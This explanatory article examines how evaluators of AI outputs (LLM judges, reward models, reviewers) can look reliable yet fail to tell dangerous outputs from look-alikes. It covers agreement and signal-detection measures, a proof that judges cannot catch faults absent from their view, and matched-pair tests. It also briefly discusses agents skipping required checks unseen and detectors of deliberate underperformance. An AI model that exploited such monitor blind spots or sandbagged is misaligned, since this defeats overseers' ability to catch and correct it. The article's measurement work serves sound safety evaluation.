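# Reliability and discrimination in evaluators of AI outputs

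## What reliability and discrimination mean for an evaluator

An evaluator of AI outputs is anything that gives a verdict or a score on what an AI system has produced. It may be a language model with grading instructions, a trained classifier, a rule-based checker or a person. Companies and researchers use evaluators to score benchmarks, to train models, and to decide whether a model or a single action may go ahead. Much of what they report about AI safety therefore depends on evaluators' verdicts.

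Researchers usually call an evaluator reliable when it gives the same verdict on the same output each time, agrees with other evaluators, or matches trusted labels on average. Discrimination is the degree to which its verdicts differ between dangerous and harmless outputs. An evaluator can be reliable in all three senses and still give the same verdict to a dangerous output and a harmless one that resembles it.

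### Kinds of evaluator and their uses

A judge is a language model or trained classifier that evaluates AI outputs. In the simplest setup, an engineer writes a prompt containing a policy and the output to evaluate, and the model returns a label such as "safe" or "violating".

A reward model is a model trained to score responses, so that the scores can train another model or select among its outputs. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual recipe. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and people or automated checks pick the better of the two. Training then adjusts the scores r₁ and r₂ so that they predict those choices:

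P(response 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. Training of this kind teaches the model which of two responses to rank higher. It doesn't set a score at which a response becomes unsafe, so anyone who wants a verdict from a reward model has to choose a threshold.

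Human reviewers range from crowd workers to specialists. They also supply many of the labels against which researchers check the other two kinds.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates two of the uses. On its Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations representing hard cases from real traffic, the main figure is the share of responses and actions that the company's safety policies do not disallow. Computing that share requires classifying each response. OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use, and monitors that page people who can stop a running workload. The third use is training. The method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) includes a reward that penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity, so a grading mistake can change the behaviour of the model being trained.

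### A worked example

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are dangerous. Another 940 are plainly harmless, such as recipes, spreadsheet formulas and holiday plans. The other 40 are look-alikes, which are harmless but share the surface features of the dangerous outputs. For example, a laboratory safety lesson may name the same toxic compounds as instructions for making them.

Evaluator A passes everything. Evaluator B flags outputs by topic, so it catches 18 of the 20 dangerous outputs but also flags 36 of the 40 look-alikes. Evaluator C flags outputs based on what they would enable someone to do. It catches 15 of the 20 dangerous outputs and flags 4 of the 40 look-alikes. None of the three flags a plainly harmless output.

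Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 98.0% for A, 96.2% for B and 99.1% for C. A, which does nothing, therefore scores higher than B, which catches nine dangerous outputs in ten. This happens because every evaluator gets the 940 easy cases right, which adds 94 percentage points to each score. On the other 60 outputs, A is right 67% of the time, B 37% and C 85%. Average accuracy depends mostly on the easy cases, which are usually a very large majority in safety work.

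### Three things that people report as reliability

Repeatability is an evaluator's agreement with itself. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping in language models, reports a typical check in which the judge classified 200 responses a second time and gave 193 of them (96.5%) the same classification. Evaluator A would score 100%, as would a judge that always chose the first response in a pair. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and found two whose test–retest reliability exceeded 0.95 even though they favoured responses by position. When shown each pair in both orders, these judges departed from an even split between first and second place by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points.

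Other researchers report agreement between evaluators. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four judges from two developers scored the same 250 responses and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.867, above the conventional threshold of 0.80. (Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, corrected for chance.) This figure doesn't show whether the judges make the same mistakes. Two copies of Evaluator B would agree on every case, including the 36 look-alikes that both flag wrongly. Raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance, is even weaker evidence. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) attributes high raw agreement among safety judges to nearly all of them giving the dominant label, "safe". According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), some of the more elaborate coefficients describe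 the set of responses more than the judge.

The third sense is a match with trusted labels on average. Accuracy is one version. A looser version compares only totals or means, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Evaluator C flags 19 outputs where 20 are dangerous, so its estimate of the danger rate would be 1.9% against a true 2.0%. It still misses a quarter of the dangerous outputs. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports that its judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the average from blind human reviewers. In a formal test of whether a judge could replace a human grader, with one expert's marks as the reference, GPT-5.4-mini passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by language models. The reviewer sample was small, so this is more a rough indication than a precise measurement.

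Usage is not settled beyond these three. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also counts robustness to bias, independence of errors between judges, and an auditable protocol as parts of reliability.

### Calibration

Some fields use "reliability" to mean calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Calibration, too, can be excellent without any discrimination. An evaluator that assigned a 2% probability of danger to each of the 1,000 outputs would be perfectly calibrated, since 2% of them are dangerous, but it wouldn't help find those 20. An evaluator that gave 60% to every dangerous output and 50% to every harmless one would separate the two groups completely, but its probabilities would be badly wrong.

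Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, criticises expected calibration error, a common summary of the gap between confidence and correctness, for mixing the ability to discriminate with a general tendency towards confident answers. For example, Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent and asked several judges to find the faulty runs. One small judge, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 99% of the faulty runs and all 100 of the clean ones. Its calibration error was 0.148, better than the 0.253 of a larger judge that did tell some faulty runs from clean ones. Three quarters of the test runs were faulty, so a judge that flags every run is right about three times in four, and fairly high confidence is not far from that accuracy.

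### The basic measures

The hit rate H, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of dangerous cases that the evaluator flags. It doesn't depend on how the evaluator treats harmless cases, which is why Mohammadi's small judge could score 99%. The false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless cases that the evaluator flags. It doesn't depend on how the evaluator treats dangerous cases; Evaluator A, for example, has a perfect F of zero. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It doesn't count the outputs that the evaluator passed, so an evaluator whose only flag was correct would have a precision of 100% even if it missed 19 other dangerous outputs.

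Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two sets of labels for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the raters assigned labels independently, each at their own overall rates. Against the true labels, kappa is 0 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.76 for C, which ranks them more sensibly than accuracy did. But kappa doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms, and it changes with prevalence, the share of all cases that are dangerous. If dangerous cases were ten times rarer and B kept the same H and F, its kappa would fall from 0.47 to 0.09.

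Researchers disagree about whether kappa is the right remedy for inflated accuracy. Norman and colleagues recommend it, and warn that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired comparisons, has a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance probably explains only part of that drop, since 85% agreement with two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest may arise because their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people had called ties, while their kappa appears to include them. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, reject agreement statistics for choosing judges, arguing that a correction for chance is irrelevant once the true labels are known.

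One argument for preferring the difference H − F, which statisticians call Youden's J, is that it determines how much of a real difference between models a judge will detect. Here H is the share of violations the judge flags, and F is the share of non-violating outputs it wrongly flags. If a share x of a model's outputs violates a policy, the judge will report the rate Hx + F(1 − x). Two models whose true rates differ by 10 percentage points will therefore appear to differ by 10 × (H − F) points, and if H − F is small, that difference will be hard to distinguish from noise. In one case, 8.3% of 1,000 labelled responses were violations. One judge had H = 0.76 and F = 0.15, and the other had H = 0.57 and F = 0.08. The second judge had higher accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), but the first had a higher H − F (0.61 to 0.49).

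When each faulty case has a correct twin, the same subtraction gives paired discrimination, Δ = H − F, where F is measured on the twins. Δ weighs a miss and a false alarm equally, regardless of their consequences. It also doesn't show whether an evaluator with a different threshold would do better.

Signal detection theory, which came to AI evaluation from psychology, addresses the threshold. It assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence of danger, and that the evaluator flags a case when the evidence exceeds a set level. The evidence varies from case to case, so dangerous and harmless outputs each form a bell curve. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines the sensitivity index d′ as the distance between the two curves in units of their spread, and the criterion c as the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

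d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function; it turns a rate into a position on the bell curve. A positive c means the evaluator is reluctant to flag. On dangerous outputs and look-alikes, Evaluator C has z(0.75) = 0.67 and z(0.10) = −1.28, so d′ = 1.96 and c = 0.30. Evaluator B has z(0.90) = 1.28 for both rates, so d′ = 0 and c = −1.28. It very readily flags anything on the topic and cannot tell dangerous outputs from look-alikes. If someone lowered C's threshold until c was −0.30, with d′ unchanged, C would catch 18 of the 20 dangerous outputs, as many as B, and flag 10 of the 40 look-alikes, compared with B's 36.

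*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish an evaluator that tells the cases apart better from one that is only more suspicious. In its own experiment, suspicion was what increased. The index d′ measures only how well the evaluator separates the cases, c measures only its threshold, and both formulas assume bell curves of equal width. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026), which applies the two measures to models that refuse requests, uses a standard correction for this. In its simplest form, the correction adds half a flag and one case to each group. With Evaluator A's 20 dangerous outputs and 980 harmless ones, it gives a d′ of about 1.3 to an evaluator that never flags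 anything. When the groups are small or unequal, it is worth looking at the raw counts before d′.

AUC is the area under the curve that plots H against F at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance. For an evaluator that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, AUC equals (1 + H − F)/2. AUC does not depend on the threshold used in practice, so a reward model with a high AUC may still pass most dangerous outputs.

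### Which harmless cases to count

Every discrimination measure compares dangerous cases with some set of harmless ones, and the choice of that set can reverse a ranking.

| Measure | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| False-alarm rate, all 980 harmless outputs | 0 | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| False-alarm rate, 40 look-alikes | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| H − F, all harmless outputs | 0 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
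| Δ, look-alikes only | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |
| AUC, all harmless outputs | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AUC, look-alikes only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

B appears to be the best of the three when measured against all harmless outputs, but it is no better than A when measured against the look-alikes. Both results are correct because the two comparisons test different abilities. B can separate dangerous topics from cookery, which has some value, but it cannot separate a dangerous answer from a safe one on the same topic, which is what a safety gate most needs to do.

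This also limits the argument for choosing judges by H − F. Collot and colleagues assume in their algebra that F is the same for both models being compared. Suppose a second model produces the same 20 dangerous outputs but 80 look-alikes and 900 plainly harmless outputs. Evaluator B, which flags nine in ten look-alikes, would report a violation rate of 9.0% for this model and 5.4% for the first, though the two are equally dangerous.

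The strictest comparison uses matched pairs, in which the two cases are identical except for the one fact that makes one of them faulty. Mohammadi explains that part of a judge's hit rate may reflect only its tendency to flag that kind of scenario, and that subtracting its flag rate on the matching clean cases removes that part. For some faults the difference must be zero, because the fault leaves no trace in the material the judge receives.

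### Precision when danger is rare

H and F are rates within the dangerous and the harmless group, so they do not change merely because danger becomes rarer. Precision does. At prevalence π,

precision = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

The numerator is the share of all outputs that are dangerous and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged. As π shrinks, the number of hits falls toward zero while the number of false alarms hardly changes. The table applies the formula to Evaluators B and C, with H and overall F held fixed for each.

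| Prevalence of danger | Precision of B | Precision of C |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86% | 98% |
| 2% | 33% | 79% |
| 0.2% | 4.7% | 27% |
| 0.02% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

At the lowest prevalence, even C, with a false-alarm rate of four in a thousand, sends reviewers about 27 false alarms for every real case.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of users' posts. When 0.1% of the content violates a policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. Specialists who reviewed the false alarms found that most were look-alikes, posts that came close to violating the policy. A false-alarm rate F averaged over easy content will therefore be a poor guide wherever look-alikes are common.

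If an evaluator flags nothing, its precision cannot be computed, and its report of zero violations gives no information about the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that a 0% reading from a judge in a production system cannot put an upper limit on the number of failures without independent human labels.

Small test sets make precision even harder to estimate. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence. If 5% of real runs were faulty, its precision would be 100% at the observed rate and 55% at the upper limit. Narrowing that range requires many more harmless cases, and a test set with few dangerous examples can also have too few informative harmless ones.

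## Theory: what agreement statistics can show, and what no judge can see

Meteorologists had a way to separate calibration from discrimination long before language models existed. They graded forecasts such as "70% chance of rain" with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into three terms. The version in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which concerns language models' assessments of their own performance, is:

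Brier = Σ(nₖ/n)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/n)(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

Murphy's decomposition groups n forecasts by their stated probability. Group k holds nₖ forecasts with stated probability fₖ, and oₖ is the share of them for which the event happened. The overall share is o. The first term is the calibration error, which Murphy called reliability. The second is resolution, which grows as the groups differ more in how often the event happened. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate o, so it is the same for every forecaster.

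### A forecaster who knows only the base rate

In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 outputs are dangerous, so uncertainty is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, which is also the highest possible resolution. The table compares four evaluators. For B and C, it replaces each flag with the proportion of flagged outputs that are dangerous, and each pass with the proportion of passed outputs that are dangerous.

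| Evaluator | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 2% for every output | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 |
| States 60% for every dangerous output and 50% for every harmless one | 0.2482 | 0.0196 | 0.2482 |
| B (flag = 33%, pass = 0.2%) | 0 | 0.0056 | 0.0140 |
| C (flag = 79%, pass = 0.5%) | 0 | 0.0115 | 0.0081 |

Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call a forecaster like the one in the first row a base rate judge. It is perfectly calibrated, but its resolution is zero because all its forecasts fall into one group, whose share of dangerous outputs equals the overall share. This is true at any base rate. For example, in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), an experiment on people's probability judgments, half the cases were positive, so a participant who always answered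 50% would have had a resolution of 0 out of a possible 0.25.

The evaluator in the second row has the highest possible resolution, yet its Brier score is more than twelve times worse than the base rate judge's. Anyone with some labelled cases could fix this by relabelling 60% as 100% and 50% as 0%. No relabelling can help the base rate judge, because resolution depends on how an evaluator groups the cases, not on the numbers it gives them. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to all proper scores, meaning scores on which forecasters do best by stating what they believe, and proves that better information raises the resolution term.

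The choice of harmless cases matters here too. Among the 20 dangerous outputs and 40 look-alikes, B flags 54, of which 18 are dangerous, and passes 6, of which 2 are dangerous. One third of the outputs in each group are dangerous, so B's resolution on these cases is zero.

Real confidence scores can also have relatively good calibration but low resolution. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a language-model judge was among three methods that tied for the lowest expected calibration error, 0.07, but its resolution, 0.029, was less than half that of a competing method. Merkle and Hartman point out that the decomposition usually requires rounding forecasts into bins, that small samples give biased estimates of its terms, and that it is hard to say how large a difference in resolution has to be before it matters.

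### KR-20 and the missing scorer

Unlike the Brier decomposition, several statistics from educational testing can be computed without labels, which makes them attractive to anyone who has a judge's verdicts and nothing to check them against. Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* examines what these statistics measure when the scorer is a language model.

The best known of the three is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20. Test designers use it to find out whether the questions on a test rank students consistently. With K yes-or-no questions, it is

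KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × [1 − Σpⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²]

where pⱼ is the share of students who pass question j and s² is the variance of their total scores. If students who do well on one question tend to do well on the others, totals spread out, s² is large and KR-20 rises towards 1. If the answers are unrelated, s² equals the sum in the numerator and KR-20 is zero.

When a judge marks AI outputs against a checklist, the outputs correspond to students, the checklist lines to questions, and the judge to the examiner. The KR-20 formula sums over outputs and lines but not over examiners, because there is only one. If the judge is too generous to a particular output on every line, that output just looks better. If it misreads one line in every output, that line just looks easier or harder. Its remaining errors look like ordinary scatter. Data from one judge under one prompt therefore contain no separate variance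 for the judge, and no calculation can recover it afterwards. For example, reversing every verdict leaves each pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and s² unchanged, so a judge that was wrong about everything would have the same KR-20 as a perfect one.

Zhu tested this on 210 short answers to science questions, each built from a known subset of ten checklist statements. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each statement was present, and 180 of its outputs were usable. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free labels. A KR-20 of 0.52 therefore doesn't show that the judge is unreliable, because a scorer that never errs would get about the same value. The match is this close partly by luck. If the judge's errors had been independent of one another, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but they clustered within answers, which raised it.

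In simulations, Zhu then held the judge's error rate at the measured 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in completeness. KR-20 ranged from 0.01, when all answers had the same chance of containing each statement, to 0.68, when some were nearly empty and others nearly complete. When the judge's error rate doubled from 10% to 20% and the answers also became more varied, KR-20 barely changed (0.451 to 0.457). The other two statistics were also poor measures of judge error. For a scorer that made no errors, one gave values between 0.54 and 0.68, and the other between 0.75 and 0.85.

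Two error rates describe the judge, and calculating them requires labels. The judge accepted 10.4% of the statements that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. If a missing statement counts as the fault, its hit rate is 89.6% and its false-alarm rate is 0.1%. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 mistakes, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite. These rates come from one judge and only 13 groups of related answers, and the 95% interval for the 10.4% runs from 5.5% to 15.5%. The algebraic point about KR-20 doesn't depend on these estimates.

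### Would more judges supply what is missing?

An obvious response is to vary the judge. Zhu suggests rewording the judge's instructions several times to measure how much its verdicts depend on the wording. Another option is to use a panel of different judges.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, developed a method of this kind, called BT-σ. Each judge compares pairs of texts and gives a probability that one is better. The method assigns every text i a score sᵢ and every judge k a parameter σₖ, and fits both at once:

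P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ))

With σₖ fixed at 1, this is the formula used to train reward models. The larger σₖ is, the less the judge's probabilities respond to differences in score, and the less weight the method gives that judge. With a single judge, σ can't be estimated, because doubling it and all the scores leaves every probability the same. This is Zhu's problem in different notation, but here a second judge solves it, because the ratio between the two judges' parameters affects the fit.

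Qian and colleagues tried the method with eight small open-weight models on a set of news summaries. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.452 when they averaged the judges' probabilities, 0.494 when they fitted scores but treated all judges alike, and 0.505 with BT-σ, a modest improvement. The best single judge reached 0.504, but identifying it required human scores.

For safety purposes, the more important finding is that 1/σₖ tracks a judge's internal consistency more closely than its agreement with humans. Across the eight judges, its correlation was 0.90 with consistency and 0.72 with how well each judge matched human rankings. A judge is inconsistent here if it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Consistency and correctness often go together, but not always. A judge that always prefers the longer text never produces such a cycle, so the method would treat it as highly reliable.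 Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without ground truth nobody can tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

Their tests covered summaries, dialogue and the relevance of search passages, but included no safety task. Safety judges sometimes agree on a wrong severity grade, and no reweighting of those judges would reveal the error. The term "discrimination" can also mislead. In the model used by *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), it means how strongly a judge responds to the consensus of the other judges, so a judge could score very highly by sharing their mistakes.

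### Evaluators as partitions

The difficulty so far has been statistical, in that the data do not contain the quantity of interest. A more basic limit is what an evaluator can tell apart. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) sets out a general theory of this limit.

An evaluator's partition divides all the cases it might receive into cells, grouping together all those it cannot tell apart. One evaluator is sharper than another if it separates every pair that the other separates and at least one more. Two evaluators are incomparable if each separates some pair that the other does not. Mahran expects this to be usual for evaluators built in different ways.

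The theory's one axiom is that an evaluator's output depends on a case only through how the case looks to it. Let P(s) be how case s looks to the evaluator and g be whatever the evaluator does next, so its verdict is g(P(s)). If two cases s and s′ are in the same cell, then P(s) = P(s′), so g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)). The evaluator therefore gives every case in a cell the same verdict. The same is true of a confidence score, a written explanation or anything else it computes from the case.

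Mahran illustrates this with worked solutions to a problem. The reasoning is either valid or flawed and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible cases. A judge that reads only the final answer sorts these into ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed case. A longer or more careful rubric doesn't change this if it still covers only the final answer. If half of the solutions with each answer are flawed, the judge could give every solution a 50% chance of being flawed and be perfectly calibrated, but its resolution would be zero. The cells limit resolution because an evaluator can't give different ratings to cases it can't tell apart.

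An evaluator also cannot reliably avoid errors on a cell that mixes dangerous and harmless cases. If Evaluator B detects only whether an output is on a dangerous topic, the 54 outputs it flags are all in one cell. It can flag all 54, pass all 54, or flag at random, which would catch some of the dangerous outputs but flag the harmless look-alikes at the same expected rate.

### Faults that leave the view unchanged

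The clearest application is to a fault outside the evaluator's view, meaning the part of the record it is shown. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) considers AI agents that work in electronic health records. An agent might order a drug without first looking up a required laboratory result, then write the same final answer it would have written after checking. A judge that reads only the final answer receives identical text in both cases.

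The proof that such a judge has an expected paired discrimination of zero takes three steps:

1. Let τ₀ be a correct run, τ the same run with one fault added, and V(τ) the view of a run. The judge's verdict depends only on the view, apart from any randomness in the judge itself, so its probability of flagging a run can be written q(V).
2. The fault leaves the view unchanged, so V(τ) = V(τ₀), and therefore q(V(τ)) = q(V(τ₀)).
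3. For this pair, the expected difference in flags is q(V(τ)) − q(V(τ₀)) = 0. Averaging over any number of such pairs still gives zero, so the expected Δ is zero.

The result holds for any model, any prompt and any amount of reasoning about the same text. The hit rate can still be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on how readily the judge flags. For example, Ghafouri's answer-only judges had a Δ of −0.01 on faults of this kind but flagged 56% of correct runs.

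A single experiment can still give a small positive or negative Δ if the judge's verdicts are random. With n pairs and independent verdicts, the standard deviation of Δ is √(2q(1 − q)/n), which is about 0.07 for 100 pairs and a judge that flags half of the outputs. In such an experiment, a Δ of 0.05 on a hidden fault would be noise.

The proof also applies only to matched pairs. When H − F is measured against all correct runs, a judge that sees only the final replies can still score high by flagging the kind of run that tends to go wrong, as Evaluator B did. Such a rule is of some use for choosing which runs to inspect, but it would stop working if agents began to skip checks in other kinds of run.

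Mohammadi notes an exception for judges that have tools, document retrieval or access to the state of the system the agent worked in. Such a judge can look up whether the check took place. In the terms of the proof, its view includes more than the text in its prompt, so the fault may change that view.

### Why an evaluator cannot find its own blind spots

A developer cannot discover these limits for cases in the same cell by asking the judge what it finds difficult, or by sending its low-confidence cases to a person. The judge computes any self-report, including its confidence, from how the case looks to it, so the report is the same for two cases it cannot tell apart.

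A test set that the evaluator labels itself has the same weakness. The evaluator would give both members of a pair it confuses the same label and later the same verdict, so it would appear to have judged both correctly. The labels have to come from someone else who can tell the two cases apart, such as a specialist or an experimenter who inserted the fault.

Mahran's result covers cases that the evaluator sees separately. A prompt that shows both cases side by side is a new case, and the theory doesn't rule out that the evaluator would notice a difference. But showing them together can't help when the two views are identical, because the evaluator would then be comparing two copies of the same text.

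### When a second evaluator helps

Two evaluators together can separate any pair of outputs that at least one of them separates. Adding an evaluator to a group therefore lets the group separate more pairs if and only if the new evaluator separates a pair that no existing member does.

This condition doesn't depend on the new evaluator's size or general quality. In the worked solutions example, suppose a second judge reads only the reasoning and ignores the answer. Its partition has only two cells, while the first judge's has ten, but together the two judges can tell all twenty cases apart. A second judge that read only the final answer would add nothing to the first, even if it were a much stronger model.

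The same reasoning limits panels such as the one in BT-σ. If every member receives the same view, the panel's combined verdict depends only on that view, so its expected Δ on a hidden fault is zero regardless of the panel's size. Repeated samples from one judge also share a partition. Averaging them can reduce random error, a benefit that Mahran's condition leaves out, but it cannot distinguish outputs that none of the samples distinguishes.

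The condition concerns what a group could distinguish, and a poor rule for combining verdicts can lose those distinctions. For example, a panel that decides by majority might have two judges that read only the answer and a third that reads the reasoning. When a solution has flawed reasoning and a correct answer, the two answer judges will pass it and outvote the third, which saw the flaw. Flagging a solution whenever any judge flags it would keep the distinction, but it would also keep every judge's false alarms.

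### Testing a detector on honest cases

Mahran also shows how a detector can look good when it is evaluated only on the cases it should catch. The example is a detector that labels a model as deliberately underperforming whenever it fails a test. Many deceptive models do fail, so the detector may catch a respectable share of them. But models that lack the ability fail too, and if the test is thorough enough to expose every weakness, the detector will flag all the weak models as deceptive.

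The remedy is to compare the deceptive models with honest models that are as weak as the deceptive ones appear. Comparing them only with strong, honest models would hide the problem, because the strong models pass and the false-alarm rate looks low. Harmless outputs that resemble dangerous ones serve the same purpose in tests of evaluators of dangerous outputs.

### Where the theory's assumptions give way

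The mathematics in Mahran's theory is standard and the proofs are short, so the main doubt is whether real evaluators fit the assumptions. The theory assumes that an evaluator either separates two cases or confuses them completely. Signal detection theory is more realistic because it lets the evidence from dangerous and harmless cases overlap to any degree. Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to partial confusion. The proof about hidden faults doesn't depend on that extension, because the evaluator's views of the two cases are identical.

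Randomness in the verdicts weakens other conclusions by a calculable amount. Mahran gives a bound for randomised answers to a test, and the same algebra applies to an evaluator judging a matched pair. If the evaluator cannot tell the two cases apart and flags each independently with probability q, it gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most one quarter. An evaluator that gets both cases right in well over 25% of pairs must therefore be telling the cases apart in at least some pairs. If an evaluator that cannot tell them apart gives m independent verdicts on each case, the chance that all are right is at most 4⁻ᵐ.

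The axiom also assumes that a judge does not remember earlier cases. Human reviewers do, and a language model may judge several cases in one conversation. A judge can detect a hidden fault if it remembers relevant information, such as an earlier complaint about the same run. Without such information, the result still holds if the experimenter randomises the order of the twins. A judge that remembers the first twin might treat the second differently, but the second is equally likely to be the correct run or the faulty one, so the expected Δ is still zero.

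The most serious limitation is that an evaluator may be able to tell two cases apart yet give them the same verdict. Mahran counts any route from input to output as perception, including copying, so a language model that can repeat its prompt word for word can tell any two different texts apart, whether or not it understands them. The theory firmly limits such a judge's ability to detect faults that don't appear in what it is shown, but places almost no limit on its ability to detect those that do.

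In Zhu's data, one answer about refrigerators never mentioned a valve, yet the judge accepted the checklist statement that the refrigerant passes through an expansion valve. The judge made the same kind of mistake on about one in ten of the checklist statements that were absent from the answers, even though it had the full answer each time.

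## Matched-pair experiments on what the judge is shown

If a fault doesn't change what a judge is shown, the judge's expected paired discrimination on that fault is zero. Several experiments from 2026 measure two things this result doesn't establish: how well judges discriminate when the fault does appear in what they are shown, and how far an ordinary hit rate can mislead. The experiments use pairs of cases that differ by one known fault.

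### How to build a matched pair

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a run that has passed independent checks for correctness. This is the clean parent.
2. Copy it and make one change at a known step, so that the copy contains exactly one fault.
3. Give the two runs to the same judge in separate prompts, with the same instructions.
4. Count the pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run, subtract the pairs in which it flags only the clean one, and divide by the number of pairs.

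Δ is the share of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run, minus the share in which it flags only the clean run. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a judge flags both runs in 40, neither in 30, only the faulty run in 25 and only the clean run in 5. Its hit rate, the share of faulty runs it flags, is 65%, but Δ is (25 − 5)/100 = 0.20. The 40 pairs in which it flags both runs raise the hit rate but not Δ, because the fault made no difference to those verdicts.

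The method comes from mutation testing, a software engineering technique that Mohammadi traces to a 1978 article by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. Programmers make small deliberate changes to a program and run its tests on each altered copy. If every test still passes, the tests have missed a known defect. In the newer experiments, the judge replaces the tests and an agent's run replaces the program.

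Mohammadi borrows a second idea from the same field, the distinction between defects that only disturb a program's internal state and those that affect its output. Each injected fault is labeled by whether it shows up in the text that a given judge receives. The label depends on the judge as well as the fault. For example, a skipped check may be invisible to a judge that receives only the agent's final reply but obvious to one that receives the list of its steps.

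A judge might also react to the editing instead of the fault. If edited runs look slightly odd, a judge that flags odd-looking runs will have a positive Δ without recognising any fault. To test for this, Ghafouri made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields of a medical order or adding a trailing zero to a reported number. These edits had little effect on discrimination, so a general reaction to edited text doesn't explain the study's main results.

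### Checking the pairs themselves

The design fails if the clean case already has faults, or if the injected fault isn't really a fault. Both problems are common. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) wanted pairs of clinical notes in which one note leaves out a fact from the consultation. They first audited 98 reference notes that clinicians had written for two public collections. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript of its consultation, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 discrepancies per note. The researchers had to repair the notes before using them as clean cases.

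Removing a fact was also difficult, because clinical notes repeat information. A panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used human annotators for this kind of check. The benchmark has 300 pairs of cases in which a model considers a proposed action, such as uploading a file. The two cases in each pair differ in one fact, such as whether the governing policy permits the upload. After automated checks on all 300 pairs, two annotators independently reviewed 120 of them against five criteria for a valid pair. Both annotators passed 105 of the 120 pairs (87.5%) on all five criteria, and they agreed on 96.0% of the individual ratings. Chen and colleagues didn't resolve the disagreements, so the true share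 of valid pairs may be higher. In the worst case, one pair in eight has no real difference in safety, and even a perfect judge would reach a Δ of only about 0.88.

### A simulated support desk

Mohammadi generated the runs with a script, so no annotators were needed. In the simulated customer-support desk, an agent has seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and make only supported claims in its reply. The desk doesn't enforce the procedure. Like a real payment system, it will pay a refund without an eligibility check, so an agent can break the rules and still reach the right outcome.

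The script produces correct runs in six scenarios, including full-price refunds, expired return windows and orders that belong to someone else. A program then edits one of the agent's tool calls or its reply, and replays the run so that the responses come from the simulated desk. The test set has 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each of six faults, 400 in total.

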